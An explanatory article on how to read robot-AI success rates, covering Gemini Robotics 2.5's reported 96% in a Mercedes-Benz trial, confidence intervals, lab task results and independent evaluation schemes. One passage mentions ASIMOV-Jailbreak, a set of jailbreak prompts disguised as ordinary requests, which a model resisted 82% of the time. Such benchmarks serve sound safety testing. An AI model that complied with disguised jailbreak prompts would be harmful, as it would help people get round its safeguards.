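Gao and colleagues' taxonomy includes hidden changes, in which an object looks the same but has a different weight, friction or fragility. RT-2 had trouble with such physical properties. In one set of tests, a pen it pushed rolled off the table, and it could not control a banana because it pushed too far from the banana's centre of mass. The March 2025 benchmark varied the size, shape and colour of objects but had no separate test for weight or friction.

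## How to check a success rate and whether others can reproduce it

Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid sorted car parts for Mercedes-Benz with a 96% success rate. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know how many trials the robot had, what counted as a failure, how often people stepped in and how fast the robot worked. The reader should also know who scored the trials and whether the scorer knew which model was running.

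### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The robots worked on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. An embodied reasoning (ER) model tracked the workflow and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, so the 96% success rate reflects both models working together.

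凤凰网 reported that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the task's duration, the number of trials or the pace of the line. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported the same in nearly identical words, so the two accounts may share a source. The table compares the press accounts with what a reader would want to know.

| What a reader needs | What the press accounts give |
|---|---|
| Number of trials | No figure |
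| Definition of failure | No definition |
| Human interventions | A statement that the robot worked autonomously, but no count of interventions |
| Speed | No task time or line pace |
| Who scored the trials | No information |
| Whether the scorer knew which model was running | No information |

These gaps could greatly change what the success rate means. A robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again loses a few seconds, while one that puts the wrong bracket in a container may cause problems later. A scorer could count both as failures or only the second. If a worker untangles the brackets whenever the robot gets stuck, some failures may never be counted. Whether the scorer knows which model is running matters most when the team compares two models, because a scorer who hopes the new one will win may decide close calls in its favor.

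None of this suggests that the 96% is false, and a result from a working production line is more informative than the same result from a lab. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model's performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. That is encouraging, but Cardenas's company makes the robot and the article gives no figure for the drop. He also said that a few weeks of post-training had improved performance significantly. The trial is therefore evidence that the system can learn a particular factory job in weeks, but not that it could do a factory job it had never practised.

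### How the number of trials changes the meaning

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, the two ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples and for rates near 100%. For 24 successes in 25 trials, it gives an upper limit of about 104%, which is impossible.

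The table shows three ways to get 96%. The last column gives the chance that the robot places ten brackets in a row correctly, assuming that each placement has the same chance of success and that failures are independent. At exactly 96% per bracket, that chance is 0.96^10, or about 66%.

| Result | 95% interval for one bracket | Chance of ten correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 80% to 99% | 11% to 93% |
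| 96 of 100 | 90% to 98% | 36% to 85% |
| 960 of 1,000 | 95% to 97% | 57% to 74% |

After 25 trials, the robot could still be nearly ready for the job or far from it, while 1,000 trials would make its reliability fairly clear, at least under the test conditions. More trials with the same brackets and bin wouldn't show how the robot handles other parts.

Treating attempts as independent is also a rough assumption. A tangled bin could cause several failures together, which would make perfect runs of ten more common than the table shows, but bad runs worse.

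Humanoid.guide's listing of July 2026 results for Apollo 2's SharpaWave hands shows how much small samples could matter. The percentages suggest 25 trials per task, though 50 would also fit. If there were 25, the 36% success rate for screwing in a light bulb means 9 successes, with a confidence interval of about 20% to 55%. The 92% for unscrewing one means 23 successes, with an interval of 75% to 98%, so the gap between these two tasks is too large for chance to explain. But the intervals for the dustpan task (32%, interval 17% to 52%) and tying a trash bag (44%, interval 27% to 63%) overlap so much that the test can't show which was harder for the robot.

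### What 4% failure means in a factory

It's also unclear whether one trial meant one bracket or one full container. Suppose a container holds ten brackets. If the robot gets 96% of brackets right, it fills only about two-thirds of containers without a mistake. If it gets 96% of containers right, its success rate per bracket is about 99.6%. Over 1,000 brackets, the robot would make about 40 mistakes in the first case and about 4 in the second.

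智东西 quoted an online commenter who argued that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. This is mostly right, but how much it matters depends on what happens after a mistake. If the ER model detects nearly all failed steps and has the robot retry them, each failure may add a few seconds. If it misses them, someone has to check the containers, and checking every container could take much of the time the robot was supposed to save.

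*Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review of robot capabilities by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses criteria that would help here. For industrial, household and navigation tasks, it assesses how often robots succeed, how they fail, how fast they are compared with a person, what they cost and whether their skills transfer to other work. It excludes robots that follow scripts or rely on teleoperation, which it describes as the large majority of industrial robots in use. An autonomous humanoid on a car production line is therefore unusual, even if it is only a proof of concept. But a factory manager would compare it with a worker or a conventional machine, and the published figures don't allow that comparison.

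### The gains on 200 laboratory tasks

Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 智东西 listed results for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a pastry with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
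| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These large gains make the headline range of "30% to 100%" harder to interpret. 智东西 takes the gains to be relative, which is the natural reading, but the mug task rose by about 159% in relative terms and the pastry task by 1,900%, and a relative gain from zero is undefined. In percentage points, all seven gains lie between 40 and 95, within the headline range. Google DeepMind may therefore have meant percentage points, or it may have averaged relative gains over whole categories of tasks. From a starting success rate of 10%, a gain of 30 percentage points would bring the rate to 40%, while a relative gain of 30% would bring it only to 13%.

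The baseline scored 0% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan, although Google DeepMind had reported 32% for a dustpan task in July. Perhaps the tasks or the robots were different, or the baseline was not the July model. The five zeros may also mean that the baseline had no training examples for those tasks. If so, part of the gain would come from teaching the new model more tasks, not from a better way of learning them. That would matter a lot to someone judging whether the underlying method has improved, though not to someone who just wants a robot to fold trousers.

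The percentages are not all multiples of 4%, so the team can't have used 25 trials throughout. If the 5% is a share of complete successes, there must have been at least 19 trials, because one success in 18 would round to 6%. With 20 trials, a perfect score on the pastry task would have an interval of about 84% to 100%.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the new model's product page, where Google DeepMind claims human-level dexterity, which it had called a goal in July. An adult who failed to fold trousers in six attempts out of ten would not have ordinary human dexterity. The tongs result may be at a human level for that task, but the reported speed gain of 20% to 30% over the baseline doesn't show how the robot compares with a person.

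Safety results have a similar gap. According to 智东西, a method that adjusts the robot's movements during a task raised the rate of safe completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Safe completion is a stricter and more useful definition of success for a robot that works beside people, but without the starting rates, readers can't tell how often the robot still does something unsafe.

### Who can test which model

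Outsiders can test the ER model more easily than any other part of the system. Hansen and Xu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google had published code for running ER 2 with Boston Dynamics' Spot. Google DeepMind still restricts its VLAs to partners and other early testers, and 凤凰网 reported that the company had not said whether or when the public would get Gemini Robotics 2.5.

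Some of the laboratory's benchmarks are public too. ERQA tests a model's answers to questions about physical scenes. ASIMOV-Jailbreak contains hundreds of jailbreak prompts disguised as normal requests. Google DeepMind reported that ER 2 resisted 82% of these attacks, and an outside researcher with access to the model and the prompts can check that figure without a robot. They can't check the 96% from the Mercedes-Benz trial, or any other success rate for Gemini Robotics 2.5.

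Partners can run the VLAs on their own robots, so Google DeepMind isn't the only organisation that sees how they perform. But partners often have a commercial interest in good results, and they choose what to publish. Apptronik's account of the factory trial is useful first-hand testimony, but it isn't an independent test.

Closed models also made comparison difficult before Gemini Robotics. In 2024, Moo Jin Kim, Karl Pertsch and colleagues introduced OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared it with RT-2-X, a closed 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2 that Google DeepMind had trained on data from many kinds of robot. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks. Other researchers could repeat only OpenVLA's half of the comparison, because they couldn't download RT-2-X. Google DeepMind has since replaced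 RT-2-X several times, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

The academic project RoboArena offers a better way to compare models. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya and colleagues had evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two models without knowing which was which, and judge which did better. The project combined more than 600 of these comparisons into a ranking of seven models. This removes two problems with a laboratory's own tests, because the developer can't pick convenient tasks and the scorer can't favour a particular model. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that evaluators at seven academic institutions took part, and that their ranking came closer to the result of a much more exhaustive test than conventional single-site evaluation did.

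RoboArena's evaluators all used the same type of robot, built around a Franka arm, so the ranking doesn't show how a model would control a humanoid. Evaluators also change many things at once, which makes it hard to tell whether lighting, position or wording caused a failure. The best of seven models could still fail most of the time, because a ranking doesn't measure how often a model succeeds.

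Neither RoboArena's summary of its results nor *RoboColosseum*'s account of them mentions a Gemini Robotics VLA. Google DeepMind could have a model tested there without publishing it, by letting evaluators send camera images to its servers and receive movements in return. The delay might hurt performance, but trusted evaluators could instead use On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself. A good result from either kind of test would be far more convincing than another result reported by the company.

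### How Google DeepMind tests its own models

Google DeepMind compares models side by side on real robots and has developed other tests that are more informative than a single success rate. Hansen and Xu described tests of ER 2 with a VLA in simulation. They also compared success rates when a human operator carried out ER 2's instructions (74%) and when a real VLA did (60%), which helps to separate bad planning from clumsy movement. If the person carried out every instruction correctly, and the VLA succeeded only where the person would have, the VLA completed about 81% (60/74) of the tasks that ER 2 had planned well. But a person may correct a poor instruction without saying so, which would make the planner look better than it is.

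The ER model can also judge a robot's progress from video, so a laboratory might use it to score trials automatically. It isn't yet precise enough to replace a person in awarding partial credit. When Hansen and Xu's team asked it to sort video frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The most ambitious of these methods replaces the real world with generated video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's robotics team trained Veo 2, Google's video generator, on robot recordings. The simulation starts with images from the robot's four cameras. The VLA takes these images and outputs the robot's next movements, and the video model predicts what the cameras would show if the robot made them. The predicted images go back to the VLA, and the cycle continues for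 eight seconds. A person then scores the video as a success or a failure.

The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, using five tasks and eight versions of the On-Device model. For familiar conditions, the team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Versions that the simulator predicted would succeed more often generally did so in the real trials.

The team measured ranking errors with a score called mean maximum rank violation. For each model, they found every other model that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. The score is the average of these largest differences across all models. Swapping two models with real success rates of 50% and 52% is therefore a tiny error, while swapping models at 20% and 80% is a serious one.

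However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The simulator can therefore help the team decide which of two models to develop further, but a success rate such as 96% has to be measured on a real robot. The tests also covered short pick-and-place tasks, so they don't show that generated video can predict how a robot will tie a bag or work through a long factory shift.

The team also used the simulator to test generalization. It edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the version that had done best under familiar conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86,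 but that number is uncertain because there were so few conditions.

All the versions tested on unfamiliar objects had low success rates. The videos suggested this was partly because the robot reached for objects it knew from training. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it went for a banana. These were 2025 models, and later ones may do better, but this result from Google DeepMind's own researchers is a reason to be cautious about that year's claims about tasks the robots had never seen.
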